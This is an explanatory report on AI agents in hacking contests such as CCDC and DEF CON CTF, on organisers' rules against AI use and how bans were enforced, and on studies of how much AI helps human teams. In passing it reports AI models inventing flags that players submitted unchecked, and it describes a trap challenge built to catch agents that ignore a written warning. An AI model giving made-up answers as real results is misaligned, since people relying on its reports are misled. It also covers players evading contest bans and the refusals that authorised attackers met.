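In the contest between Anthropic's team and Cowen and Anderson, models from the same family attacked and defended one network. Attack and defence required much of the same skill. For example, an agent that recognises newly installed software with weak security can warn the owner or break in.

We can't tell from the result which side Claude helped more. The attackers were experienced people who chose the agents' tasks and corrected them, while the defending agents worked mostly alone. Nobody ran the same match without AI. The regional comes closer to a comparison, because four of eight student volunteers on the attacking side used Qweary's agents and the other four worked by hand. Qweary calls the difference in output immense, but there were few volunteers and Qweary built the tool. Qweary also suspects that those who worked by hand learned more.

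Anthropic expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the near term. It argues that AI makes simple attacks faster and cheaper, and that an attacker needs to succeed only once while a defender must succeed every time. CCDC is a poor test of the second claim, because a team that suffers a break-in loses some points and plays on. A company may also detect an intruder before serious harm occurs. The final gives more support to the first claim, because a few people could attack many machines at once.

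Magill thought this was bad for the contest. In his view, attackers who used to be quiet and methodical now flooded the students with automated tests of every web application at once, and the students could learn little from reacting to them. His team lost access to its whole network on the second day, which may have influenced his opinion. He still thinks both sides should have AI, since real attackers use it.

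Claude's safeguards also hindered these authorised attackers. Several met refusals, especially when they directed agents at a simulated water-treatment plant. This caution is reasonable when the model cannot verify that the plant is simulated. Anthropic's systems flagged Qweary's account overnight for a suspected breach of the company's terms, and Anthropic restored it by morning after Qweary filled in a form. Outside contests, the company banned at least 832 accounts for malicious cyber activity in the year to March 2026, according to its report *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026). That spring, it also restricted its Claude Mythos model to a small number of trusted organisations.

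### Anthropic's motives and the reliability of its reports

Anthropic says it enters contests because they allow comparison with humans and provide new challenges whose answers cannot be in the training data. It adds that contests last long enough to strain a model's memory but leave no time to retrain it, and that in defence events human opponents adapt to what the model does. The entries revealed things that a benchmark could easily have missed, such as the effect of an aquarium on the model, which few researchers would have thought to test.

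Anthropic also gains publicity and goodwill. It gave Axios an exclusive preview of its 2025 results before Lucas's DEF CON talk, and it paid for cash prizes at a 2026 student contest, according to UCSB's *Scoreboard from the iCTF 2026* (2026). At the Western regional, it offered each student team $100 of Claude use. Sponsored accounts for both attackers and defenders ran through a logging system, so Anthropic could study how each side used Claude.

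Anthropic's 2025 report is fairly trustworthy on the basic results, because organisers did the scoring and Anthropic disclosed two scores of zero, the late start and the advantages Claude had in the defence events. The summary of Lucas's talk is more flattering. It describes Claude as successfully fending off attacks at CCDC but omits that Claude finished in the lower half of the regional.

Anthropic's interpretations need more checking. Anthropic started Claude 32 minutes late at AI vs. Humans and calculates that Claude would have placed 22nd overall and first among the AI teams if it had started on time. Palisade's results list two other AI entries in 20th and 21st place, so 22nd would have made Claude third among the AI teams. Claims about how little help Claude got from people are harder for outsiders to check.

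Most of the public detail about the 2026 competitions comes from attackers, students and journalists. Anthropic's red-team blog index has entries up to June 2026 but lists no contest report after August 2025. Anthropic's logs from the Western regional could help show how much Claude contributed to each side and how often people had to step in.

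## DEF CON Capture the Flag, 2025 and 2026

In April 2025, Claude solved no challenges in the qualifying round of DEF CON CTF, an annual hacking contest that players often call the hardest. At the final that August, an AI agent solved a challenge on a live broadcast before the player who had started the agent noticed. By the 2026 qualifier, teams were declaring how they used AI.

### From the qualifier to the final

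The qualifier is an online jeopardy contest that anyone can enter. In 2026 it lasted 48 hours, and CTFtime gave it a weight of 63.22 in its team ratings, well above the average for the live contests in the CTFusion study. Twelve teams earned a place in the 2025 final in Las Vegas.

The final is mainly an attack-defence contest. The organisers place new flags in every team's services at regular intervals, according to SRLabs' *Competing at the DEF CON CTF Finals 2025* (2025), an account by a member of the eighth-placed team, Friendly Maltese Citizens. The network is open only during the day, but players can prepare attacks and repairs overnight.

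Teams can score from flaws they did not find themselves, because they record the traffic that reaches their services and can often replay a rival's exploit. Like many other teams, Friendly Maltese Citizens did this in the first stage of a challenge about a virtual jukebox, because nobody on the team knew enough about audio to write an exploit quickly. Teams can also copy one another's patches, although some hide a back door in theirs to catch anyone who does. Josh Wang, whose team SuperDiceCode came third in 2025, told Georgia Tech that the format rewards good infrastructure and tools in a way that jeopardy contests do not.

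The final also includes King of the Hill challenges, which run for several hours and change after every round, and a tournament called LiveCTF. In a LiveCTF match, one player from each of two teams races to solve a jeopardy-style puzzle, with commentary on YouTube. The organisers design these puzzles so that a top player can solve them in under about an hour.

### An agent in the 2025 qualifier

A model much smaller than Claude helped the second-place team in the same qualifier where Claude failed. *Solving CTFs with AI Agents* (Green, 2025) describes using o3-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model, on a challenge called nfuncs. The challenge was a 3-gigabyte program containing thousands of small puzzles, each of which unlocked the next. A person could solve any one of them but would not have had time to solve them all.

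Harrison Green, playing for SuperDiceCode, solved the first few puzzles by hand and saw that they shared a structure. Green then divided the work into two steps, wrote instructions for each, gave the model a way to run code, and built an automatic check on its answers. The model worked out the rule behind each puzzle and wrote a program to solve it. It ran overnight and got through about 100 puzzles for around $20.

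Green's team then noticed that many of the puzzles were repetitive enough to solve with an ordinary script, and switched to one because it was faster and cheaper. The team used one of the model's solutions in the later work. The agent was good enough for the first part of the challenge but too slow for the second, and the team switched too late to decode more than a quarter of the second part. The agent had saved people from studying the puzzles one by one, which may be why they were slow to notice the repetition.

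In this contest, Anthropic tested Claude on whole challenges, while Green had already found the structure of one challenge and needed o3-mini only for the repeated steps. The results show how much a skilled person can get out of a weak model, but they provide little evidence about which model was better.

### Blue Water's agents in LiveCTF

Blue Water, a team that combines players from several others, won the LiveCTF tournament at the 2025 final. At the start of each match, its player launched an AI agent and then tried to solve the challenge by hand. According to SRLabs, the agent solved the challenge on its own in three of Blue Water's five matches. In one match, it submitted the flag while the player was still working. DEF CON's *Call for Hosts* (2026), a page of conference news, adds that the player, Sampriti, learned of the win from a judge.

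DEF CON and Georgia Tech each describe only one solve, without ruling out others, so the count of three depends on the SRLabs account. Its author worked out most of the technical details by rewatching the broadcasts. The agent appeared to be based on Devin, a commercial coding agent, with about ten copies running at once. Blue Water itself had published few details by that October.

In these matches, the human and the agents worked separately on the same problem, and the team needed only one of them to succeed. An opponent without agents was therefore racing against a strong player and perhaps ten agents. The short, self-contained puzzles also suited the agents. That spring, Petrov and Volkov had estimated that AI could solve about half of the challenges that took people an hour. Three out of five is in line with that estimate, though five matches are far too few to test it.

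Some players thought Blue Water's approach bordered on cheating, but it was within the rules, and the organisers recognised the team at the closing ceremony. Luna Tong, a member of Blue Water, told Georgia Tech that the team was surprised by how well the tool worked.

The agents had less effect on the overall result. Blue Water came second in the final, behind Maple Mallard Magistrates, which won for the fourth year in a row. *CTFs in the AI Era* (2026), an article by the security company Include Security, reports that models were a major help with two challenges at DEF CON that August but not particularly useful for the rest. It does not identify the two challenges, explain how people and models shared the work, or specify whether its assessment covers LiveCTF. DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, whose final took place at the same conference, was a separate competition for automated systems.

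### New organisers and declared AI use

Nautilus Institute, which had run the contest since 2022, retired after the 2025 final. Its successor is the Benevolent Bureau of Birds, a group of more than 30 students and alumni from the University of British Columbia (UBC) and Carnegie Mellon University. UBC (2026) reports that the group won a fixed four-year term through competitive bidding. Its members had played for Maple Mallard Magistrates, the team that won the last four finals, and now had to write challenges for teams with agents.

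When DEF CON introduced the group in March 2026, it said Blue Water's unnoticed win had been an exciting novelty and added, "we expect that novelty to be the norm." The 2026 qualifier kept LiveCTF and King of the Hill alongside the usual puzzle categories.

A joint Brazilian team called pwn de queijo entered that qualifier under the declared AI policy "HumanLedAi". CloudLabs UFSCar's *DEF CON Quals 2026* (2026), an account by one of the groups in the team, explains that the rules allowed AI help as long as people led the work. The label implies that there were other categories, but the account does not list them, describe what the rules prohibited, or specify how the organisers distinguished leading an agent from merely starting one.

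Such a declaration is hard to check. *The CTF scene is dead* (2026) complains that players ignore rules against language models and that organisers of open online events can hardly enforce them. The essay's author is a former member of thehackerscrew, which finished one place behind GPT-5 at ASIS CTF. The final would not be much easier to police, since in 2025 most members of Friendly Maltese Citizens worked from a hotel suite and others could connect from elsewhere.

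### A human-led entry

Pwn de queijo solved 20 challenges and finished 28th of 686 teams. About 73 people took part, including professionals, university staff and at least one high-school student. The Chinese electronics company Xiaomi donated access to its MiMo language models. The team divided work between people and agents.

One challenge, rfc1149a, began with photographs of paper strips covered in digits, which were a record of web traffic. Many members typed in the digits by hand as the night went on, while others reassembled the messages. The photographs lacked the piece of information they needed most, but Henrique Marcomini, a UFSCar graduate, realised that the surviving data could narrow down what it had been. The method also required knowing, to the second, when the missing message had been sent, and members tried at least two wrong times. Another player, known as itzin, then asked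 an agent to infer the time from the rest of the traffic. The agent found it, and the team got the flag.

The agent contributed a small but necessary part of that solution. It succeeded where experienced people had made mistakes, because those people had already turned a pile of photographs into a precise question. When the account's author tried to repeat the last step in June, the contest server no longer accepted any of the possible answers, so the description of that step is based on the team's memory and chat logs.

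The other challenge, night-owl, went badly. The team received a radio recording that supposedly came from handheld devices students use to answer quizzes in class. After people separated out the tones, an agent concluded that they fitted a pattern of 32 possible values. The pattern was wrong, but it looked neat enough that the team followed it for some time. When the results made no sense, people handed the remaining possibilities to agents, which tried many ways to decode the recording but never produced readable text.

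After the contest, another team's solution showed that much of the Brazilian team's signal analysis had been correct. People had assumed that the recording must identify the students, as a real classroom system would. That assumption misdirected the search as much as the agent's pattern did. Agents made it easy to keep searching, but trying more combinations could not correct the assumption. CloudLabs UFSCar, which failed to solve the puzzle, understandably blames its misleading story, but at least one other team solved it.

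These two examples are not enough to determine how much AI contributed to the team's 28th-place finish. Only one of them, rfc1149a, was among the team's 20 solves, and the account omits how the team earned the other 19.

### The August 2026 final

Blue Water won the 2026 final with 578,103 points, about 27% more than 0x4b52, which came second with 454,797. SuperDiceCodeLovers came third with 425,686. Georgia Tech, which had nine people on the winning team, reports that play lasted about seven hours on each of the first two days and two and a half on the third. Teams could again work overnight.

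The new organisers invented much of the technology in the challenges. Players had to program in a language made of bird emoji, work with a custom computer architecture and explore an alternative internet with its own versions of web standards. They also had to protect Netscape Navigator, a browser from 1994. A new rule let a team recover some of the points for a stolen flag if it found that flag in its recorded traffic. Kevin Stevens, a doctoral student on Blue Water, built and maintained a service to do this.

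The technology invented for the challenges may have made them harder for models. Members of Organizers, a semi-retired team of players, told Include Security that models struggle with poorly documented software and with subjects with few published solutions. But a capable agent can learn an unfamiliar language from a description or by experimenting. No published results show how agents did on the bird-themed challenges.

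Blue Water had used AI agents the year before and very likely used AI again, but no finalist has publicly established how much AI contributed to the team's win, and Georgia Tech's report on the final does not mention it. According to Stevens, Blue Water had come second three years in a row, and the team that had won each time was now running the contest, which offers a simpler explanation for the win. AI Village's HalCTF was a separate contest and provides no evidence about the final.

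### Whether elite finals show that human skill still decides

People who think AI has not ruined CTFs often point to DEF CON. Include Security reported in April 2026 that models could not solve most of the challenges there on their own. The company argued that these challenges still decide who wins, because a challenge is worth more when few teams solve it. Even *The CTF scene is dead* acknowledges that AI cannot solve everything at DEF CON.

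This evidence is getting old, since Include Security's DEF CON examples date from August 2025. The firm noted that by December, agents could apparently solve the cryptography challenges at hxp, another difficult contest, without help. Models have improved a great deal since then, and the two that beat the British government's hardest cyber range in 2026 are far newer than anything Blue Water could have used in 2025.

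The argument about scoring also fits the qualifier better than the final. In an attack-defence contest such as the final, a team can earn points repeatedly from an exploit, even a copied one, until the other teams repair the flaw. An agent could therefore earn its team many points without solving anything difficult, by quickly attacking an easy service or finding a rival's exploit in recorded traffic. The strongest teams are also likely to be good at building agents. A win by such a team shows that its people still matter, but not how much of the result came from their skill at hacking and how much from their skill at using AI.

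The former thehackerscrew player objects to the DEF CON argument because teams usually reach elite finals through easier qualifiers. If agents can handle those, fewer people with the necessary skill will face the challenges that still need it. Money may also matter more. In *Announcing the Save CTFs Fund* (2026), OtterSec, a security company that grew out of the CTF scene, offers $100,000 to help contests adapt and describes CTFs as having become pay-to-win. OtterSec has also become more selective about sponsoring jeopardy contests, the format of DEF CON's qualifier.

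The top three results in the 2026 final do not yet show strong teams being pushed out. Blue Water came second in 2025, and SuperDiceCodeLovers, judging by its name, has some connection with the team that came third that year. Newcomers relying on agents would be more likely to take the last few qualifying places, which the top three results do not cover.

The objection is more convincing as a warning about the next generation of players. DEF CON finalists have usually spent years improving in easier contests, where, according to the essay, beginners now see little reward for their effort. If fewer beginners persist, the effect on the final may not be visible for a long time. Jungwon Lim, a member of the 2025 winning team, had played in DEF CON CTF since 2012 and had reached every final since 2014.

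## Online contests of 2026 and the rules their organisers wrote

In March 2026, Veria Labs won BSidesSF CTF, a 48-hour jeopardy contest attached to a San Francisco security conference, with an AI system it had built in a weekend. The company builds agents to find vulnerabilities for large businesses. According to Veria Labs' *CTF Agent*, the system solved all 52 challenges. CTFtime's *BSidesSF CTF 2026* (2026) lists Veria Labs first of 688 teams, but 15 other teams also had the full score of 6,244 points.

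### The 16-way tie at BSidesSF

The first 16 teams had equal scores, so their order depended only on how quickly each had finished. Include Security, which took part, reports that teams solved most challenges within minutes of their release. A team could therefore lose places by being slow to notice a new challenge, and a team that could pay for more agents and faster computers had an advantage.

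CTFtime's rating formula gave faster teams many more points, although all 16 teams had captured the same flags. Each team received 25 rating points for its full score, plus 25 divided by its place, so first place earned 50 points, second 37.5 and sixteenth 26.6.

In 2025, only the winning team came close to solving everything. Include Security does not think the 2026 challenges were much easier. Its account's author came fifth playing alone in 2025, and estimates a 2026 finish of about 75th without AI. The company's team came 17th using a coding agent on a $100-a-month subscription, with some human steering.

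The estimate of 75th place is one player's guess, but other contests also had more ties at the top. Help Net Security's *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* cites Hack The Box data in which the number of teams solving every challenge rose from two in 2024 to 15 in 2026. The top 50 teams all finished with the same score in the 2026 picoCTF, the student contest in which Claude had placed in the top 3% a year earlier.

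Veria Labs calls its system autonomous but does not say how much people helped during the contest. Include Security says the top ten teams fully automated their play, but also that agents failed on a few challenges that involved research in public sources. People may therefore have helped with some of the 52 challenges. Human expertise certainly mattered before the contest, since Veria Labs' founders came from .;,;. (pronounced "smiley"), the top American team on CTFtime in 2024 and 2025.

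Veria Labs then published the system for anyone to download. *The CTF scene is dead* argues that a high ranking is not even a good measure of skill with AI, because so much of this software is freely available. The system used commercial models from Anthropic and OpenAI, so those companies kept some control over its use.

Include Security doubts that such a win shows much about professional security testing. A contest challenge may be a 200-line program, while a client's software can have millions of lines, and a tester who strays outside the agreed limits can do real damage. The company sells this kind of testing, so it has an interest in the conclusion. It also notes that people who have found real flaws with AI often narrowed the search until it resembled a CTF challenge. An attacker who can choose a small target may be able to do the same.

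### DiceCTF and the cost of competing

The organisers of DiceCTF's 2026 qualifier set no policy on AI. A player who also helps run a contest called RITSEC blogged that almost all of their friends thought nobody could place well in the qualifier without letting a model do at least some of the solving (sylvie.fyi, 2026).

*The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag Competitions*, a July 2026 study by Macaulay and colleagues at the University of Warwick, reaches the same conclusion. Several teams openly credited their agents with first bloods, and solve times fell unusually steeply in the opening minutes. Agents also solved nearly all the challenges in pwn, a category that players had considered fairly safe from AI. These findings explain why players believed that a high place was impossible without AI, though they don't prove it.

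Macaulay and colleagues also relay a report that one team spent about $8,000 on model credits at a major European contest in October 2025. They do not name the team or the contest, or say where the figure comes from. If the figure is right, the team spent more than five times BSidesSF's first prize of $1,500.

Players call the advantage of a larger AI budget "pay-to-win". The evidence suggests that money matters much more at the very top of the rankings than elsewhere. Include Security's $100 subscription was enough to solve almost everything at BSidesSF, and a larger budget would mainly have bought speed. But when several teams solve everything, which is becoming more common, speed decides their ranking.

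*CTFs and AI* (Apvrille, 2026) reports that fewer than 30% of players surveyed at Ph0wn, another 2026 contest, had a paid AI account. At Insomni'hack, a more competitive event, nearly all teams seemed to have one. The teams Apvrille spoke to had usually not bought a subscription just for CTFs, but used one from work or a friend. This lowers the cost for people who already work in security, but does little for a student without such connections.

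### Five positions on AI

Macaulay and colleagues combined a review of published benchmarks with observation of contests in the 2025–26 season, including their own play. They also followed public discussions on Reddit, Discord and CTFtime and interviewed three people for 30 to 60 minutes each. From the public discussions they identified five recurring positions:

- **AI is a tool.** Players have always looked for an edge, from debugger plug-ins to published solutions, and writing good prompts is the latest skill.
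- **AI is cheating.** A search engine finds information, but a model can work out the solution, so the flag no longer reflects the player's own thinking.
- **AI is acceptable under conditions.** A player may use it to explain established techniques, or in beginner events, but not to solve something new or to win a place in a final.
- **AI is acceptable if disclosed.** Secret use is the main problem, because nobody can tell what a solved challenge demonstrates.
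- **AI makes contests pay-to-win.** If winning is all that counts, teams have to buy the strongest models and run as many copies as they can afford.

A player can hold several of these views at once. Someone who considers AI a legitimate tool may still object to losing to a team with a larger budget.

Macaulay and colleagues argue that the dispute cannot be settled until organisers say what a contest is for. An event meant to find the fastest route to a flag can allow everything, but one meant to develop or rank human skill needs limits. The argument is persuasive as advice to organisers, but players who agree that a contest should teach may still disagree about whether a chatbot helps people learn.

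The three interviewees, who appear under pseudonyms, disagree about AI but all return to purpose. Elmer, a cryptography player at national-team level, accepts using AI to explain a concept but says agents ruin the competition. Jammy, an experienced player, uses AI extensively and says people will take the quickest route if only the flag counts. Hani, who designs challenges, compares a ban on AI to a ban on calculators but worries that younger players skip the hours of practice that build understanding.

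The interviewees' agreement is weak evidence, partly because one of them had seen an outline of the study's argument before the interview. The researchers acknowledge this and describe the small, self-selected sample as illustrative. They did not count how often each position appeared online, so the study cannot show which is most popular.

Apvrille's conclusion that 80% of CTF players see no issue with using AI is too strong for the survey behind it. That total includes 30% who just wanted to win "with or without AI" and another 30% who wanted to take their time and learn, also with or without it. Only 20% chose the answer that welcomed AI as a new way of solving challenges. The respondents had also all chosen to play at Ph0wn, so the survey missed anyone who had already given up on CTFs.

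Macaulay and colleagues found that by mid-2026 agents had similar abilities in cryptography, web and pwn. Agents reliably solved easy and intermediate challenges but still failed at some of the hardest. They had become capable at cryptography first and at pwn last, though they improved quickly at pwn once they began to make progress. The researchers call their findings a snapshot, and newer models have appeared since.

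### Bans, separate scoreboards and trust

Organisers tried several kinds of rule in 2026.

| Contest | Rule on AI | Reward for playing without it | Checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| LakeCTF final | No generative AI, apart from machine translation | The contest's only ranking | None promised |
| KalmarCTF | Allowed, but teams could declare low use | A separate scoreboard without prizes | None; teams policed themselves |
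| UMassCTF | Agents allowed in one division and banned in the other | An unofficial leaderboard without prizes | None; honour system |
| RITSEC | No AI for solving challenges | The contest's only ranking, with prizes for some students | Review of leading teams, then bans |

DEF CON's qualifier, as described earlier, instead asked teams to declare how they used AI.

LakeCTF's *The no-LLM policy* explains why the organisers rejected a partial limit. They wanted a rule that everyone could understand, and feared that free models would soon be good enough to make a ban on paid ones pointless. They said they would not enforce the policy, because a determined player could always run a model on a private machine and CTFs already relied on trust to prevent teams from sharing flags.

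In the final, 80 players in ten teams competed for eight hours at the Swiss university EPFL. EPFL (2026) reports that players enjoyed the ban, and one said that CTFs had recently become mostly about who had the better AI. As the host, EPFL had reason to publicise positive reactions. The finalists had also asked for something to be done about AI, so they were unusually willing to follow the rule.

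The scores at LakeCTF ranged from 1,843 to 657, with no ties. Squid Proxy Lovers, one of the 16 teams with a full score at BSidesSF, came seventh with 1,032 points. The team .;,;., which Veria Labs' founders came from, finished second, 14 points behind the winner. This suggests that some people who do well with agents belong to teams that are also strong without them, although the line-ups may have differed.

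KalmarCTF's separate scoreboard for people offered no prize. sylvie.fyi considers this a strength because nobody had a reason to lie to get onto the board, while Macaulay and colleagues consider it a weakness because nobody had much reason to enter. Both are right, since a prize would give people more reason to enter and more reason to lie. The Warwick researchers don't say how many teams used Kalmar's board, but Jammy described another contest's human-only division, which attracted little interest. On CTFtime (2026), three of about 20 voters praised Kalmar's separate board in their comments, and none criticised it.

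UMassCTF (2026) gave its "Old Fashioned" division the same challenges as the regular one. Players in that division could ask a chatbot questions or have it write a script, but could not hand a whole challenge to an agent. Only the regular division earned CTFtime points, so a team that wanted them could submit its flags in both divisions. The organisers said the experiment might fail and promised to publish their findings. The UMass Cybersecurity Club's *Blogs and Writeups* page lists no such report, and its newest entry dates from December 2025.

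*CTF Edition 2026-2* (2026), from the company Fluid Attacks, describes a one-day contest in July with 267 active players, a $3,500 prize and separate "Unrestricted" and "AI-Free" rankings.

### The bans at RITSEC

RITSEC, a student group at the Rochester Institute of Technology, enforced its ban in an online contest in April 2026. According to sylvie.fyi, whose author led the work on challenges, the organisers disqualified a little over 100 of around 800 teams. CTFtime (2026) lists 663 teams in the final table, which is roughly consistent with those figures.

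The organisers looked for teams that had solved certain challenges faster than a person plausibly could and asked them to explain their solutions. Teams that had done the work usually explained it with enthusiasm, but many others sent polished text that a model had obviously written. The clearest sign of model use was an invented flag, like those Claude had made up at PlaidCTF, that a player had submitted without checking.

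Macaulay and colleagues praise RITSEC for never treating one sign as decisive, and say the bans came after the contest. According to sylvie.fyi, however, the organisers removed some teams during play and based most bans on an invented flag alone, asking questions only if somebody appealed.

About 20 banned teams appealed, and the organisers reinstated one. That team, WombatWarfare, finished fourth, a place it would have lost if the ban had stood. The appeals do not give a reliable error rate for the bans, because the organisers were judging their own decisions and most banned teams never appealed.

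The ban affected the strongest teams most. Of the top 50 teams on CTFtime at the time, 36 played, and the organisers disqualified 28 of them. This shows how common AI use had become among leading teams, but it does not give a rate for the whole field, because the organisers mainly checked the top of the scoreboard and disqualified whole teams even when only a few members had broken the rule. Some of those members had lied to their teammates.

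In comments on CTFtime (2026), several players praised the organisers for acting, while others complained of vague rules and arbitrary bans. The complaint about the rules has some merit, because the published rule barred using AI "to autonomously solve challenges", but the organisers took it to cover giving a model any challenge file. A player who asked a chatbot about one file and then solved the challenge by hand could have thought this was allowed.

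Two of the banned teams apparently belonged to AI companies. According to sylvie.fyi, Anthropic staff ran one, called jeanclaude, and people from the Chinese company Z.ai ran the other. Somebody from Anthropic acknowledged the complaint and said the company was adding measures to prevent a repeat. Companies can test models on the challenges without submitting flags, so they have little excuse for entering a contest that bans AI.

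The number of teams a contest bans can be a misleading measure of AI cheating. BYUCTF, another university contest, prohibited all AI help. In *We Had to Ban 65 Teams to Get a Top 10 Leaderboard* (2026), a post on camel4.dev, one of its organisers says AI use was often hard to prove, and that the most common cheating they detected was opening a second account to get around limits on wrong answers.

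### Challenges and scoring designed for AI

Some organisers tried to write challenges that people could solve and models could not. At Insomni'hack, the top team used AI to solve 27 of 30 challenges. Of the other three, one involved a file so large that the organisers handed it out physically, one involved a video game on a real console, and one involved talking the organisers into giving something away. LakeCTF had players fish a plastic duck out of a paddling pool with a piece of string.

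Physical tasks like these work only when the players are present. Silly CTF, which ran online, instead set a trap with a challenge that contained a flag and warned readers they would be banned for submitting it. A person would read the warning, but an agent told only to find and submit flags might ignore it. The designers admit that such a trick stops working once people know about it.

More conventional designs also become easier for AI over time, because players publish solutions and developers train new models on them. Players from the team Organizers told Include Security that challenges requiring guesswork are among the harder ones for AI, but that people tend to dislike them. An organiser who uses such challenges to stop AI agents can therefore drive away human players as well.

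OtterSec thinks the problem lies in jeopardy scoring. A challenge is either solved or unsolved, so once agents can solve nearly everything, the rest depends on luck and budget. Its $100,000 fund is for formats that measure how well teams do against each other. The company does not see existing attack-defence and King of the Hill contests as a complete answer, because they can reward early starts, large teams and knowledge of the scoring system.

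In June 2026, OtterSec's Michael Debono tried out a challenge in which teams studied an unfamiliar shooting game, then wrote cheats and bots to beat one another at it. Debono says the leaderboard reflected each team's effort well and that teams found different approaches. He also says the challenge encouraged players to exploit the format, and that he does not know how to adapt the idea to web, pwn or cryptography. Because the challenge allowed AI, a high rank would still show only what a team and its models could do together.

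### Why a rule works in a room and fails online

Macaulay and colleagues explain the difference with a calculation. A player tempted to break a rule compares the advantage of using AI with the penalty multiplied by the chance of being caught. If a ban would harm a team four times as much as cheating would help it, cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of being caught exceeds one in four.

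At an in-person contest, somebody can watch a player's screen or ask an awkward question. The UK Cyber Team's final gave players locked-down laptops that blocked even copy and paste. One competitor still reached an AI feature through a search page, but the organisers spotted it in the network traffic. Being caught is also likely to be worse in person, since the player may have travelled a long way and has to face teammates and rivals.

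In an online contest, the organisers see only submissions and traffic to their own servers. A banned team may lose little more than one weekend's result, and can often register again under another name. RITSEC raised the chance of being caught, but only near the top of the scoreboard and with a great deal of work. Its most useful sign also depended on teams not checking their model's answers before submitting them, and a team that did check would have been much harder to identify.

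Removing prizes lowers the gain from cheating but does not eliminate it. RITSEC reserved its prizes for American college teams and RIT students, so many other teams could win only rating points and status. Their members used AI anyway, though some said they had not read the rules.

The calculation does not fully explain LakeCTF, whose organisers promised no checks. If the rule held there, it was probably because ten teams that wanted it were sitting in the same place. Kearns, Jones and colleagues (2026), who organise picoCTF at Carnegie Mellon University, make a similar point about classrooms and clubs in *Skill or Shortcut?*, their study of the contest. In those settings, people can watch one another work and agree on what is fair. The researchers suggest using global contests mainly for learning and making serious comparisons locally.

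In contests with an online qualifier, a team that follows the rules may lose its place in the final to one that doesn't, and enforcing the rules strictly at the final cannot restore it. UMassCTF's organisers created their division partly because teams that disliked agents felt forced to use them to keep up.

### Learning, ranking and access for beginners

PicoCTF has the most data on what has changed for beginners. In 2026, nearly half of active first-time players solved at least one hard challenge, compared with between 20% and 26% from 2021 to 2024, excluding an unusual 2022. The median time before someone solved a hard challenge fell from around 40 minutes in 2024 and 2025 to five minutes in 2026.

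Kearns and colleagues did not record which tools players used. They argue that AI is the most plausible cause because challenge difficulty had stayed stable and the solves came too early to look like leaked answers. Their argument is strong for the sudden jump in 2026, when agents were also sweeping other contests. It does not show how many newcomers had learned with AI beforehand and how many had it solve the challenges for them.

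The researchers found that returning players became less likely to improve their position relative to the field. Of those whose second contest came before AI tools were widely available, 84% improved, compared with only 41% of those whose second contest came after 2023.

The comparison is weaker evidence of lost learning than it looks. As Kearns and colleagues acknowledge, a player can improve and still fall in the rankings if everyone else improves faster. The earlier group was also much smaller, at 800 players against 3,824, and all of them had returned in 2022, when picoCTF had an enlarged set of challenges. The comparison did not test what either group could do without AI.

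The interviews in the Warwick study illustrate how learning might suffer. Jammy had meant to learn cryptography but never did after finding that a model could do it all. Elmer helped run an event for younger players that provided a model deliberately limited so that it could explain ideas but not solve challenges. Many teams tried to get answers from it, failed, and gave up instead of attempting the challenges themselves.

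The same study also describes a newer player who was stuck on a pwn challenge. An AI assistant identified the kind of problem and suggested where to look without supplying the flag, and the player was able to continue. In another challenge, an assistant confidently reconstructed a ship's route but got it wrong, and checking its answer by hand was the most instructive part. Because the researchers chose these examples to illustrate their argument, the examples show that AI can help a beginner learn, but not how often it does.

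People can also get hacking results without having security knowledge. Yamog (2026), in *How I (my bots) went from developer to hacker in 2 hours*, describes entering a contest in late February with no security training. Yamog had built coding agents for one of its challenges, used them on the rest in the last two hours, and reached fifth place. The organisers then kept the contest open, and over the next two weeks Yamog solved 57 challenges and took first place. Nobody else's result from those extra weeks is available for comparison, and Yamog was already an experienced software developer. Even so, the case is more relevant to unskilled attackers than a win by Veria Labs, whose founders were already expert hackers.

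Employers can now learn much less about a person from a ranking, at least in open online contests. They would learn more by asking a candidate how they solved a challenge, much as RITSEC's organisers found when they asked teams to explain themselves. How much a beginner loses depends more on how they use AI, but the scoring rewards the quickest method whether or not it teaches them anything.

Hani described one compromise intended to protect both learning and access. Organisers prohibit AI for most of the contest, then allow it in a short closing phase, with monitoring and fewer points for each challenge. Beginners would have a reason to try a problem themselves first and a way to get help afterwards. Online, organisers would still have to trust players not to use AI before the closing phase.

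## How much AI helps human teams

Researchers use "uplift" to mean how much better people do at a task with AI than without it. In several contests in 2025 and 2026, teams that used agents did better on average than teams that relied less on AI or didn't use it. None of these contests shows how much of the gap AI caused, because teams chose for themselves how to use it.

### A campus contest with recorded chats

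*Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (February 2026) is the closest look at how people work with AI during a contest. Researchers at IBM and William & Mary, an American university, followed 41 of the 95 players in a 24-hour campus event. Most were undergraduates. Seventeen had never played in a CTF, and only three counted as experts. A security company helped write 17 new challenges, so no solutions were online.

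The researchers gave these players CTFriend, a chat assistant that ran three of Anthropic's Claude models and stored every exchange. Players usually ran the commands it suggested on their own computers, and they submitted the flags themselves. The 38 players left 2,299 messages in 168 chats. One trained researcher labelled these by type of behaviour. Surveys before and after the contest recorded what players expected and what they thought of the results.

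Before the contest, 80% expected to work with the AI by trial and error, and about 60% expected to refine its answers together with it. In the chats, players most often pasted in a whole challenge with an instruction such as "solve this". Such delegation made up 38% of a typical player's tasks, while more cooperative ways of working averaged 16%. The researchers also report that teams handed over larger pieces of work as the contest went on, which they attribute to time pressure. Their main figures compare players' intentions with their behaviour over the whole event. This supports the claim that people delegated more than they had planned, but is weaker evidence that delegation rose steadily.

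Most players had also said they would want to understand the AI's code before running it. But the median time between the AI suggesting a command and the player sending back the result was 23 seconds, and players rejected fewer than 1% of suggestions after looking at them. The challenge author, who reviewed some of the chats, thought such players had become an interface between the AI and the computer.

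### Why human instructions became the bottleneck

Players with more experience using AI on security challenges succeeded in 62% of their tasks, compared with 27% for those with little or none. The experienced players were more likely to work through a problem with the AI in steps. The strongest players also gave the AI information it could not have had otherwise. One high-scoring team pointed out that a server seemed to be delaying its replies on purpose, which gave the AI a direction to follow.

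Weaker players tended to paste in output with little comment and could spend a long time on a wrong idea. Some kept asking for the whole solution in the same chat, which the researchers call "answer shopping" and compare to playing a slot machine. This tactic worked 13% of the time. Novices also received most of the refusals. One was refused after asking for a target's social security number without explaining that the target was part of a puzzle.

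Many players blamed the model for these failures, and after the contest only 44% still planned to use AI in security work. The researchers blamed the players' instructions more, because agents running the same Claude models did better than most human teams.

That comparison supports the researchers' conclusion, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the instructions, because the best agents could also run commands and install tools themselves, which gave them an advantage in speed and equipment. The 62% and 27% figures have a similar problem. The researchers measured experience with AI by asking how many security challenges a player had already solved with its help, and somebody who has solved more than ten has probably also learned some hacking.

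### Agents on the same challenges

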